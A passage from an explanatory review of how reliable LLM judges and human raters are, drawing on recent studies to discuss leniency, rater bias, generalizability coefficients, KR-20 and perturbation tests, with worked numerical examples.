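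In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judges as between ten runs of one judge. Rerunning one judge would therefore have revealed only a small part of the variation.

### Changing the scale without changing the order

Item response models can include the discrimination term that the Rasch formula lacks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a *graded response model*, in which the probability of a score of at least k is

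P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The thresholds bₖ show how much quality the judge requires for each score, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. The slope a shows how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality θ. Choi and colleagues fitted the model to seven judges, each with four slightly different wordings of its prompt. They compared the judges on estimated quality because some judges never used the lowest scores and so had fewer thresholds.

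For the coherence of summaries, all seven judges' estimates rose steadily with the human scores, but at different rates. Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges judged the same quality as people did but used a different scale. That conclusion is a little generous, since individual scores on the text tasks correlated only 0.2 to 0.5 with human scores, and an average can rise steadily even if a judge misplaces many individual cases. For the visual quality of edited images, estimates sometimes fell as human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were responding to something else.

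The choice of rating scale also affects agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Their measure of agreement falls when scores differ in level or spread, as well as in order. Agreement between the average person and the average LLM was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100.

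The 0–5 scale's small lead is weak support for using it everywhere, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. The SummEval results are more informative. Human and LLM scores there were fairly well correlated, but agreement was only 0.58 even on the 0–5 scale. Much of the shortfall came from differences in the scores' level and spread, which researchers can correct if they have some human scores.

### Single scores, averages and rankings

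How much leniency matters also depends on how many scores a developer averages. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the questions in two benchmarks and judged all the answers, including their own. On single MT-Bench scores, judge-by-case disagreement and noise together had a larger variance than the judges' average offsets for all five models. On MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions, the offsets had the larger variance for four of the five.

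Averaging over a benchmark removes most of the disagreement but none of the offset. For GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, the variance from offsets was 0.34 and the variance from disagreement and noise was 0.56. Averaging over 80 questions leaves the offset variance at 0.34 but reduces the variance from disagreement and noise to 0.007.

But Zhu and colleagues estimated the offsets separately for each model, so an offset combines a judge's general leniency with its opinion of that model. This matters for rankings. A judge that adds a point to every model's score doesn't change their order, while a judge that favors one model may. Both kinds of difference appear in the judges' average scores on MT-Bench:

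| Judge | Average score given | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | 7.87 | 8.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | 8.39 | 9.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | 6.09 | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | 7.16 | 9.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | 5.99 | 8.68 |

Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are about equally lenient, but Qwen hardly distinguishes between the five models, while Claude puts the best and worst 2.69 points apart. Splitting all 25 averages the same way as the three-judge grid attributes 43% of the variance to the models, 35% to general leniency and 22% to judge-by-model disagreement. On MindEval, the shares are 63%, 20% and 17%. Leniency was no more stable here than in the essay study: Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but stricter than average on MindEval.

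Three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on the judge. General leniency can't explain this, since it affects all models equally. The top three models had panel averages between 8.61 and 8.75, so small disagreements were enough to change the winner. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges across questions, so that each one scores an equal share of every model's answers. In simulated rankings with five judgments per question, the winner differed from the full panel's 20% of the time with rotation and 51% of the time with a single judge.

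Reasonably capable current judges therefore seem to differ more in leniency than in how well they order cases when they have no official answer to check against. Leniency matters most when a score must reach a fixed threshold, when a developer reports how common a behavior is, or when a new version of a judge replaces an old one partway through a comparison. If one judge picks the best of several answers or ranks several models, its general leniency cancels out.

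## How accurate are the human raters who supply the labels?

The scores that human raters give AI outputs have the same components as an LLM judge's scores. Most studies of LLM judges treat human labels as the truth, so the raters' errors distort the accuracy these studies measure.

### Fifteen raters and 19 sources of summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analyzes 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early research on summarization. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models trained in different ways.

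At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. The raters' weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence and between 0.47 and 0.50 for the other three qualities. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to skew, since most raters rarely used the lower end of the scale. Skew doesn't fully explain the result for factual accuracy, where raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time but differed by two points or more 22.6% of the time. The rubric may be partly responsible, because it allowed at most a 5 for a summary with any unsupported statement. A rater who missed a small error and gave a 7 would be at least two points above one who noticed it, because of a difference in discrimination rather than severity.

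Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a many-facet Rasch model that also estimated how each rater used the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Under Cronbach's rule about spread, keeping to the middle is sensible for a rater who can't tell summaries apart very well.

The ratings may also contain halo. The four scores had an average internal consistency of 0.85, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between any two of them. Without true scores, we can't tell how much of this correlation comes from the raters.

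Correcting for the raters changed the ranking of the models. The model T5 ranked first by raw average. After the correction, two models that OpenAI trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a rater who is equally harsh on all 19 can't change how they rank. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, because they couldn't estimate a combined one, so the 19 sets of estimates may not share a zero point. They call their results a proof of concept. The study provides stronger evidence that trained raters differ in severity than that the corrected ranking is right.

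### Careless raters and raters with different standards

Some raters barely read what they rate. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures sycophancy in chatbots, compared an AI judge with 99 people who rated how strongly a reply expressed belief in a claim. They produced 1,883 ratings, 71% of them in less time than it takes to read the text at 250 words per minute. Only 45% of the raters passed both attention checks.

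Even after the researchers removed the suspect ratings, one person's rating correlated only 0.51 with the average of the others, while the AI's correlated about 0.72. When people rated the attitude expressed in users' prompts, which is easier to see, the correlations were about 0.77 and 0.82. The AI's advantage could come from fewer lapses of attention rather than better judgment, since a single person's rating includes that person's lapses.

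In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people connected with the author labeled 73 replies from Gemini models as sycophantic or not. The average kappa was 0.58 over nine of the ten pairs of raters. The study excludes the tenth pair, describing its kappa as undefined, because one rater, like the always-"safe" judge, gave the same label to all 18 replies the two had in common. But kappa is undefined only if the other rater also gave all 18 that label. If the other rater used both labels, kappa is zero, and the right average is the 0.52 that the study reports for all ten pairs.

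Raters may also disagree because they have different standards. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, which examines labels of racist text, sorts raters into groups with similar views and gives each group its own scale of severity. It then estimates each rater's threshold and discrimination on that scale. A rater who often contradicts the majority may therefore discriminate well by the standards of a smaller group. The method can't determine which group's scale should supply the gold labels.

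Most published datasets don't allow this kind of analysis. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often omit the identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person. The paper uses toxicity ratings and safety ratings from a varied pool of raters, and accounting for differences between raters weakened the statistical evidence for differences between AI systems. More ratings of each item help, but *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten are too few for many common metrics.

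### When people and models share a stereotype

More ratings can't solve the *criterion problem*, the difficulty of finding a standard of truth that is independent of the judges. Suppose people and an LLM judge both believe that chatbots flatter users who ask about relationships and are frank with users who ask about code. They label 100 replies:

| Topic | Does the reply flatter the user? | Number of replies | People's label | LLM judge's label |
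|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Yes | 20 | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Relationships | No | 30 | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Code | Yes | 20 | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |
| Code | No | 30 | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic |

The judge agrees with the human raters on every reply, so its kappa is 1. But the raters are right about only 50 of the 100 replies. They flag half of the flattering replies and half of the others, so their Youden's J is zero.

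In the earlier example of insults and jokes, comparing judges with the gold labels within each category exposed the judge that guessed, because those labels were correct. Here the human raters guess too, so their labels don't vary within a topic and can't be used to tell whether the judge is guessing. Researchers would need outside evidence. For instance, they could pose as users with opposite opinions, ask the chatbot the same question, and see whether its answer changes.

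Averaging more raters doesn't help either. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality of an output plus a bias that all raters share plus noise that is private to that rater. If the bias has variance B and the noise has variance V, and the two are independent, the error in the average of m raters has variance

B + V/m

Adding raters shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The next table assumes that true quality, bias and noise are independent and each have a variance of 1. The LLM judge in the table has the same bias as the raters but no noise.

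| Number of raters averaged | Correlation of their average with the truth | Correlation of their average with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The judge's correlation with the truth is 0.71 in every row, but with 25 raters the judge seems almost perfect. A judge whose scores were exactly right would correlate only 0.70 with the same 25 raters, so a researcher would prefer the biased judge. The correction for unreliable gold scores doesn't help, because it counts a shared bias as reliability.

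Some evidence suggests that language models have learned common human stereotypes. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts about groups such as castes, religions and nationalities. When the models completed sentences, 81.5% of their answers matched the common stereotype. When they judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, 53.7% of their answers matched it, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. Claude Haiku 4.5's share on the plausibility task was only 15.6%, so the result depends heavily on the model and the task. The researchers didn't ask the models to judge AI outputs, so their results make it plausible that people and LLM judges share errors but don't show how common those errors are.

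### Items with more than one reasonable label

Some items have no single correct label because a careful rater could accept more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A rater must pick one answer in a *forced choice*, but can mark every answer that seems reasonable in a *response set*.

A forced choice can favor the wrong judge if people and models settle their doubts differently. In this invented example, people find 40 comments clearly toxic, 40 clearly acceptable and 20 that could go either way. Everyone has to answer "toxic" or "not toxic":

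| Comments | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 30, not toxic for 10 | Toxic |
| 40 clearly acceptable | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 20 that could go either way | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Agreement with people | | 90% | 80% |

Judge A scores higher because it resolves doubtful cases the way people do, even though it misses ten clearly toxic comments. If everyone could answer "either", and both judges recognized the doubtful cases, Judge B would agree with people on all 100 comments and Judge A on 90.

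Guerdan and colleagues proved that researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every case (for example by including "maybe"). In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. One rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well as three with an incomplete set. Raters' random mistakes had less effect on the choice of judge, but they could seriously distort estimates of how common a behavior is.

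They then compared five LLMs on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often raters who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Agreement with the most common human label always favored Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when they measured how often a judge would make the same decision as people about which comments to block, the best judge depended on the assumption:

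| Assumed chance that "toxic" was also acceptable | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: same decision as people | Mistral Small: same decision as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Guerdan and colleagues' main result, that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one, matches the 30% row. They didn't measure that 30%, and the winner is a poor judge. The assumption changes only the human decisions. For Mistral Small's agreement to rise from 6% to 100%, about 94% of the comments must have switched from "allow" to "block" on the human side, and Mistral Small must have been flagging all of those comments from the start. It was therefore close to a judge that calls everything toxic. The example shows how much can depend on the meaning of a human "no", but it gives no reason to think that Mistral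 Small can tell comments apart. (These figures come from the first version of the paper, which later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.)

### What does it mean for a judge to be "human-like"?

Another approach is to test whether a judge agrees with people as much as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 LLMs compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and mark each one right, partly right or wrong. Three trained annotators did the same, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

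A judge first had to correlate at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 of the 54 did. Han and colleagues then calculated

z = (judge's average kappa with the three people − average kappa among the people) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

Twenty-three judges were "human-like" (z between −1 and 1) and four were "super-consistent" (z above 1).

The published scores don't quite fit this formula. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.786, below the human average of 0.801, yet its z was positive, at 0.18. The calculation must have used a lower human average, of about 0.78.

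A larger problem is that three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers, and one careless rater makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the three human kappas are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78. A judge with an average kappa of 0.77 fails, with a z of about −1.8. If a careless third rater lowers two of the human kappas to 0.55 and 0.53, any judge with an average kappa between about 0.50 and 0.77 counts as human-like.

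Failing the test doesn't show that a judge discriminates badly, because kappa also falls when a judge is too severe. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's, but its kappa is 0.45 and its z is −15.2. None of the 54 real judges had a correlation above 0.88, so the hypothetical judge orders answers better than every judge that passed, and adding 0.3 to its scores would correct its severity.

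Han and colleagues leave open whether the super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases. Ordinary noise could explain the result. If people's scores correlate at 0.80 because each person adds independent noise to a shared view, another person's scores would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of three people's scores. A judge that reported the shared view without noise would correlate at about 0.96 with that average. The best LLM reached 0.88, so on this assumption it was only slightly less noisy than a person.

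A judge that passes may still make its mistakes on different answers than people do. Some of its agreement with people may also come from knowing how often answers of a given kind are correct. The answers came from four models and six datasets, and the models had no documents, retrieved documents or the right documents. Some of these groups probably contain many more correct answers than others, and Han and colleagues don't report agreement within each group. All the judges also had a reference answer, so passing is weak evidence that a judge would do well on tasks without one, such as judging sycophancy.

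*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes *rater equivalence*, which replaces a pass mark with the number of human raters needed to match a classifier's performance. Researchers divide the raters into two groups, use one group's labels to score the classifier, and use the other's to build human competitors. The resulting number is more informative than calling a judge human-like, but it can't reveal a bias that both groups share.

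### Seven criteria for replies to people with psychosis

Pooling several criteria can also make agreement look better than it is. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* reports kappa both overall and by criterion. The researchers took 16 descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations from the clinical literature, had Claude rewrite them as messages to a chatbot, and collected replies from four models. Two people each answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Each person produced 448 labels.

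The two raters had a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write the criteria, but neither rater had clinical training. Three LLM judges then answered the same questions:

| Judge | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

On individual criteria, the LLM judges' kappas ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini, the latter for judging whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote's lowest kappa was 0.34, for judging whether a reply embellished the delusion.

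Pooling criteria can inflate the overall kappa. Suppose there are two criteria with 64 replies each, and the correct answer is "yes" for 8 replies on the first and 56 on the second. A judge that always answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second has only what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, and its kappa is zero on each criterion. But it is right on 87.5% of all 128 answers, and chance agreement is 50% because half of the correct answers are "yes". Its pooled kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.75, the same as Gemini's overall kappa in the study.

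It's unclear whether this happened in the psychosis study, because the paper doesn't report how often each criterion was met. Gemini's perfect agreement about professional help can't have come from knowing what is typical, because that alone would give a kappa of zero on a single criterion. The published figures don't settle the question for the other criteria, but the researchers released their data, so others can calculate the base rates and compare the pooled kappa with the average of the seven separate ones.

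The human kappa of 0.80 is also pooled across criteria. If the two raters often disagreed about what counts as embellishing a delusion, the low agreement on that criterion may be due as much to unclear labels as to weak judges. The sample is small too, at 64 replies per criterion.

Following the criteria correctly doesn't guarantee good labels either. One criterion counts challenging a user's delusion as a fault. But the paper cites guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. The criterion may still be right for chatbots, which can't assess a patient as a clinician can. If it's wrong, two raters who apply it perfectly will agree on the wrong label.

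### Where better labels could come from

Expert panels can help when ordinary raters lack knowledge, but experts don't always agree. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that AI developers now employ psychologists and psychiatrists to rate chatbots' replies, and that these experts rarely agree on what is safe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes that the safety of mental health AI often depends on a few such specialists. If experts disagree because their ideas of good care differ, averaging their scores hides the disagreement and may produce a label that none of them would defend. Publishing each expert's labels at least lets others see where the experts disagree.

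Tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems, do not depend on raters' opinions. They are the best test of whether a judge can recognize a correct answer, but few of the behaviors that worry developers can be checked this way. Llama 3.3 70B also ranks very differently on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, so skill at judging one kind of task may not carry over to another.

Researchers can also construct cases with a known flaw, as Chen and colleagues did with restaurant recommendations that broke exactly one requirement. The intended label may still be wrong if the case doesn't turn out as planned. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the generator of each test item recorded the range of levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which a given option should count as correct. A rater then estimated the range from the finished item. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of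 items and differed by at most one level at each end for 83.2%. Many of the differences were systematic, since the rater tended to extend short ranges and trim long ones.

Constructed cases are especially useful for detecting stereotypes that people and models share, because researchers can hold the topic constant. For example, they could write two replies to the same relationship question, one flattering and one frank. People and models that assume relationship advice is sycophantic would label both replies sycophantic, and comparing their labels with the intended ones would reveal the error on the frank reply.

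## What can be learned about a judge without correct labels?

Many teams have thousands of verdicts from a judge but no correct labels to check them against. They can still measure how much the verdicts depend on chance and on the wording of the instructions. By deliberately altering some outputs, they can also test whether the judge's verdicts change. These methods don't measure how often the judge is right, and neither do several popular statistics that seem to.

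### What varies and what stays fixed

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how well scores from one set of conditions generalize to others. Each condition that could vary, such as the prompt's wording or the choice of judge, is a *facet*. A study can measure how much scores depend on a facet only if the facet varies.

Suppose one judge scores 500 outputs and gives an extra point to any output with bullet points. Those outputs score higher on every run. A second judge without this habit would score them differently, showing that at least one of the judges has a quirk. With only one judge and one prompt, the judge's habits can't be separated from real differences between the outputs. The judge's leniency can't be detected either, because it raises every score equally.

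Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with invented data. In it, three models score 120 short texts from 0 to 5 under four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. If we average the scores over w wordings, m models and r runs, the *generalizability coefficient* is

G = T / [T + W/w + M/m + C/(wm) + R/(wmr)]

T is the variance of the texts' average scores over all acceptable conditions, here 1.089. W, M and C measure disagreement about which texts are better, between wordings (W = 0.052), between models (M = 0.154), and between particular combinations of the two (C = 0.072). R is the noise between runs, here 0.108.

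With one wording, one model and one run, the four error terms add up to 0.386, so G is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Running the judge five times shrinks only the last term, from 0.108 to 0.022, and raises G to 0.78. Even unlimited runs couldn't raise G above 0.80. Using four wordings once each shrinks W, C and R, and raises G to 0.84.

| Wordings | Models | Runs | Scores needed per text | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
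| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

G ignores differences in severity because they don't change the order of the texts. A second coefficient counts them as error too, which matters when a score has to reach a fixed mark. This second coefficient is 0.67 for a single score.

A researcher who only reran one model with one prompt would report a much higher figure. W, M and C would be the same on every run, so they would count as signal instead of error, giving (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/1.475, or 0.93. That figure measures only how well one run predicts another.

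A judge at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small judges pick the best of five answers 100 times. McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient, was between 0.42 and 0.80 at higher temperatures and exactly 1 for every judge at temperature 0, where even a bad judge would get a 1.

Kishore chose the variances, so the example can't show that extra runs are generally not worth their cost, but real data give that claim some support. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the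 standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Wording matters more for individual verdicts. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 judges labeled 880 items under two wordings that asked for the same thing. The test compares each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt, which separates the effect of rewording from ordinary noise. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was large enough to matter in practice. This is compatible with Messing's result, because a new wording can change many verdicts in both directions without changing the average.

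Varying every facet still doesn't expose a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built one into the example by making all three models favor longer texts. The bias increased T, and therefore G. The models' average score still had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters. The problem appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length.

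### Ten-point checklists and 210 answers

*Internal consistency*, which Cronbach's alpha measures, is cheaper to estimate, since it needs only one run of one judge. For yes-or-no items, the usual version of alpha is called KR-20:

KR-20 = [K/(K − 1)] × [1 − Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s²]

K is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of answers that satisfy item i, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, the totals spread out and the coefficient approaches 1.

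A high KR-20 does not necessarily mean that a judge is good. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu tested this with 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own ten-point checklist. Zhu put a random selection of the points in each answer, and so knew exactly which ones it contained. Zhu usually replaced a missing point with a sentence on the same topic that said something different. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each point was present.

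KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels. Both values are "poor" by a rule of thumb that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty quote, even though a judge that made no mistakes would get the second.

KR-20 depends mostly on the answers being judged. If all the answers are about equally complete, their totals differ only by luck, and even a perfect judge gets a KR-20 near zero. Zhu simulated judges with the real judge's error rate of 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each point, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% for some answers to 90% for others. In another pair of simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.45, while a judge with a 20% error rate had 0.46 because the answers it judged varied more.

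The judge's labels and the gold labels gave almost the same KR-20 partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Instead, the errors tended to occur in the same answers, which made the checklist points look more consistent and brought the coefficient back up. With so few questions, the true difference between the two values could also be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

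Two more elaborate statistics had the same weakness. At a pass mark of five points, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index was 0.60 for the judge's labels and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81, but both were lower for the error-free labels, at 0.54 and 0.78. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a rate of correct decisions. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer would get the right result if the ten points were a random draw from a longer list.

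Zhu raises a related objection to Choi and colleagues, who treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Their measure includes several prompt wordings, but it too falls when the scored samples are similar in quality, so the same judge could fail on one dataset and pass on another.

### Leniency and discrimination in the same data

Measured against the gold labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the absent points (about 84) and wrongly rejected 0.1% of the present ones (one point). These error rates could not be determined from KR-20.

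With "present" as the positive label, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.896, so its Youden's J is about 0.90. In signal detection terms, its d′ is about 4.3 and its criterion is about −0.9, which means it tells present points from absent ones very well and leans strongly toward "present". The d′ estimate is rough because the sensitivity depends on the one present point that the judge rejected.

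The judge's total scores were 0.46 points too high on average. Based on the published figures, subtracting 0.46 from every score would reduce the typical error only from about 0.97 points to 0.85, because the leniency was uneven. Three of the questions contained 46 of the 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 errors. Rewriting those five points would probably help more than lowering every score by the same amount. Leniency also explains the wrong pass-or-fail decisions, since at least 12 of the 13 must have passed answers that should have failed.

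These error rates come from one judge and may be too favorable. Zhu's program couldn't read the output for 30 of the 210 answers, including every answer to two of the questions, so the results cover 180 answers to 13 questions. If all 30 count as wrong decisions, accuracy at the pass mark falls from 92.8% to 79.5%. The intervals are wide because answers to the same question share a checklist. For example, the interval for the rate of accepting absent points runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. Zhu also worded each point identically in every answer that contained it, so the task is closer to spotting a sentence than to judging an explanation. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on these error rates, since it follows from the formula and the simulations.

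### Changing an output on purpose

Without correct labels, testers can change one thing in an existing output and check whether the verdict changes when it should. A good judge needs *invariance*, meaning it ignores edits that don't matter, and *sensitivity to edits*, meaning it reacts to those that do. It needs both because a judge that always answers "safe" has perfect invariance but no sensitivity.

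A program can make some edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes cutting off the last sentences, altering the numbers or repeating sentences as padding, each of which makes a text worse regardless of its original quality. Whether other edits matter depends on the criterion. *SANE* (2026) gives the example of formatting, which may be irrelevant to whether a text is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it looks professional.

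Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organization RAND tested both properties in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). In one test, they edited records of AI agents at work, either to add violations of a rubric or to make the agent's behavior comply with it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 added violations and passed 15 of 16 compliant records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and passed 12. Both have a J of 0.63, but Claude leaned toward passing records and Gemini toward flagging them. With only 16 records of each kind, this difference in leaning could easily be due to chance.

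Dev and colleagues also conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than changes in meaning do, but their results for student essays don't support this well. The judges gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation, and only 37.5% of the time for unedited copies, so there is little sign that the formatting changes caused the errors. A test of invariance needs the baseline that *JudgeSense* uses, which is the judge's agreement with itself on identical input.

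### Seven judges of overstated claims

The most careful test of both properties is in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied restaurant recommendations). The researchers had a language model edit sentences that stated a scientific finding no more strongly than the evidence allowed. Some edits widened the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the order of clauses or the level of formality.

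Three people compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and said whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate the claim. The researchers kept 96 of the 190 control edits. They dropped all the edits that added length or detail, because the three people disagreed too often about whether these edits changed the claim. The test therefore doesn't cover length, one of the best-known sources of bias in LLM judges.

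Seven judges then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts, using a cutoff for each judge that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged by the control edits. The last column is J for detecting a real change (invariance plus sensitivity minus one), calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity to all overstating edits | Wider claims | More confident claims | J |
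|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.15 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.07 |
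| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.26 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the overstating ones. Llama 4 Scout missed more than 90% of the overstatements, but a team that tested only harmless edits would have rated it among the best of the seven judges.

Sensitivity still depends partly on where each judge's cutoff lies. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 8 of the 96 control edits and Gemini after 3. Gemini is level with Claude or slightly ahead on d′, which accounts for the cutoff, scoring about 1.6 to Claude's 1.5. Claude also gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0. But noise can't explain most of its sensitivity, because noise would have changed its verdicts on the control edits too.

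All seven judges noticed wider claims more often than more confident ones, by 0.121 on average, with an interval from 0.052 to 0.189. They were least sensitive to the deletion of a hedge such as "may", at 0.210. But they noticed the removal of a stated condition, which counts as a more confident claim, more often than two of the four kinds of widening. These results may understate the judges' sensitivity, because the judges appear to have graded each sentence separately, which is harder than comparing the two side by side, as people did. Most of the seven are also small or inexpensive models, so the results may not hold for the strongest judges.

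Several planned measurements are missing. The abstract and conclusion state that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the results section says the researchers haven't measured this. The paper also says they tested repeated voting and panels of judges as remedies, then lists both as not yet run. They haven't tested other languages, a finer set of verdicts or a less strict filter on the edits. Their claim to be the first to measure sensitivity is also incorrect, because Dev and colleagues did so five months earlier, with far fewer cases.

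Testers can also keep the output and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because an answer that neither recommends seeing a doctor nor advises against it fails both a criterion that requires the recommendation and the opposite criterion.

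### Which questions need gold labels?

Zhu sorts questions about judges by the evidence that each one requires. The following table adds the questions that several judges or edited outputs can answer:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How often is the judge right? | Gold labels |
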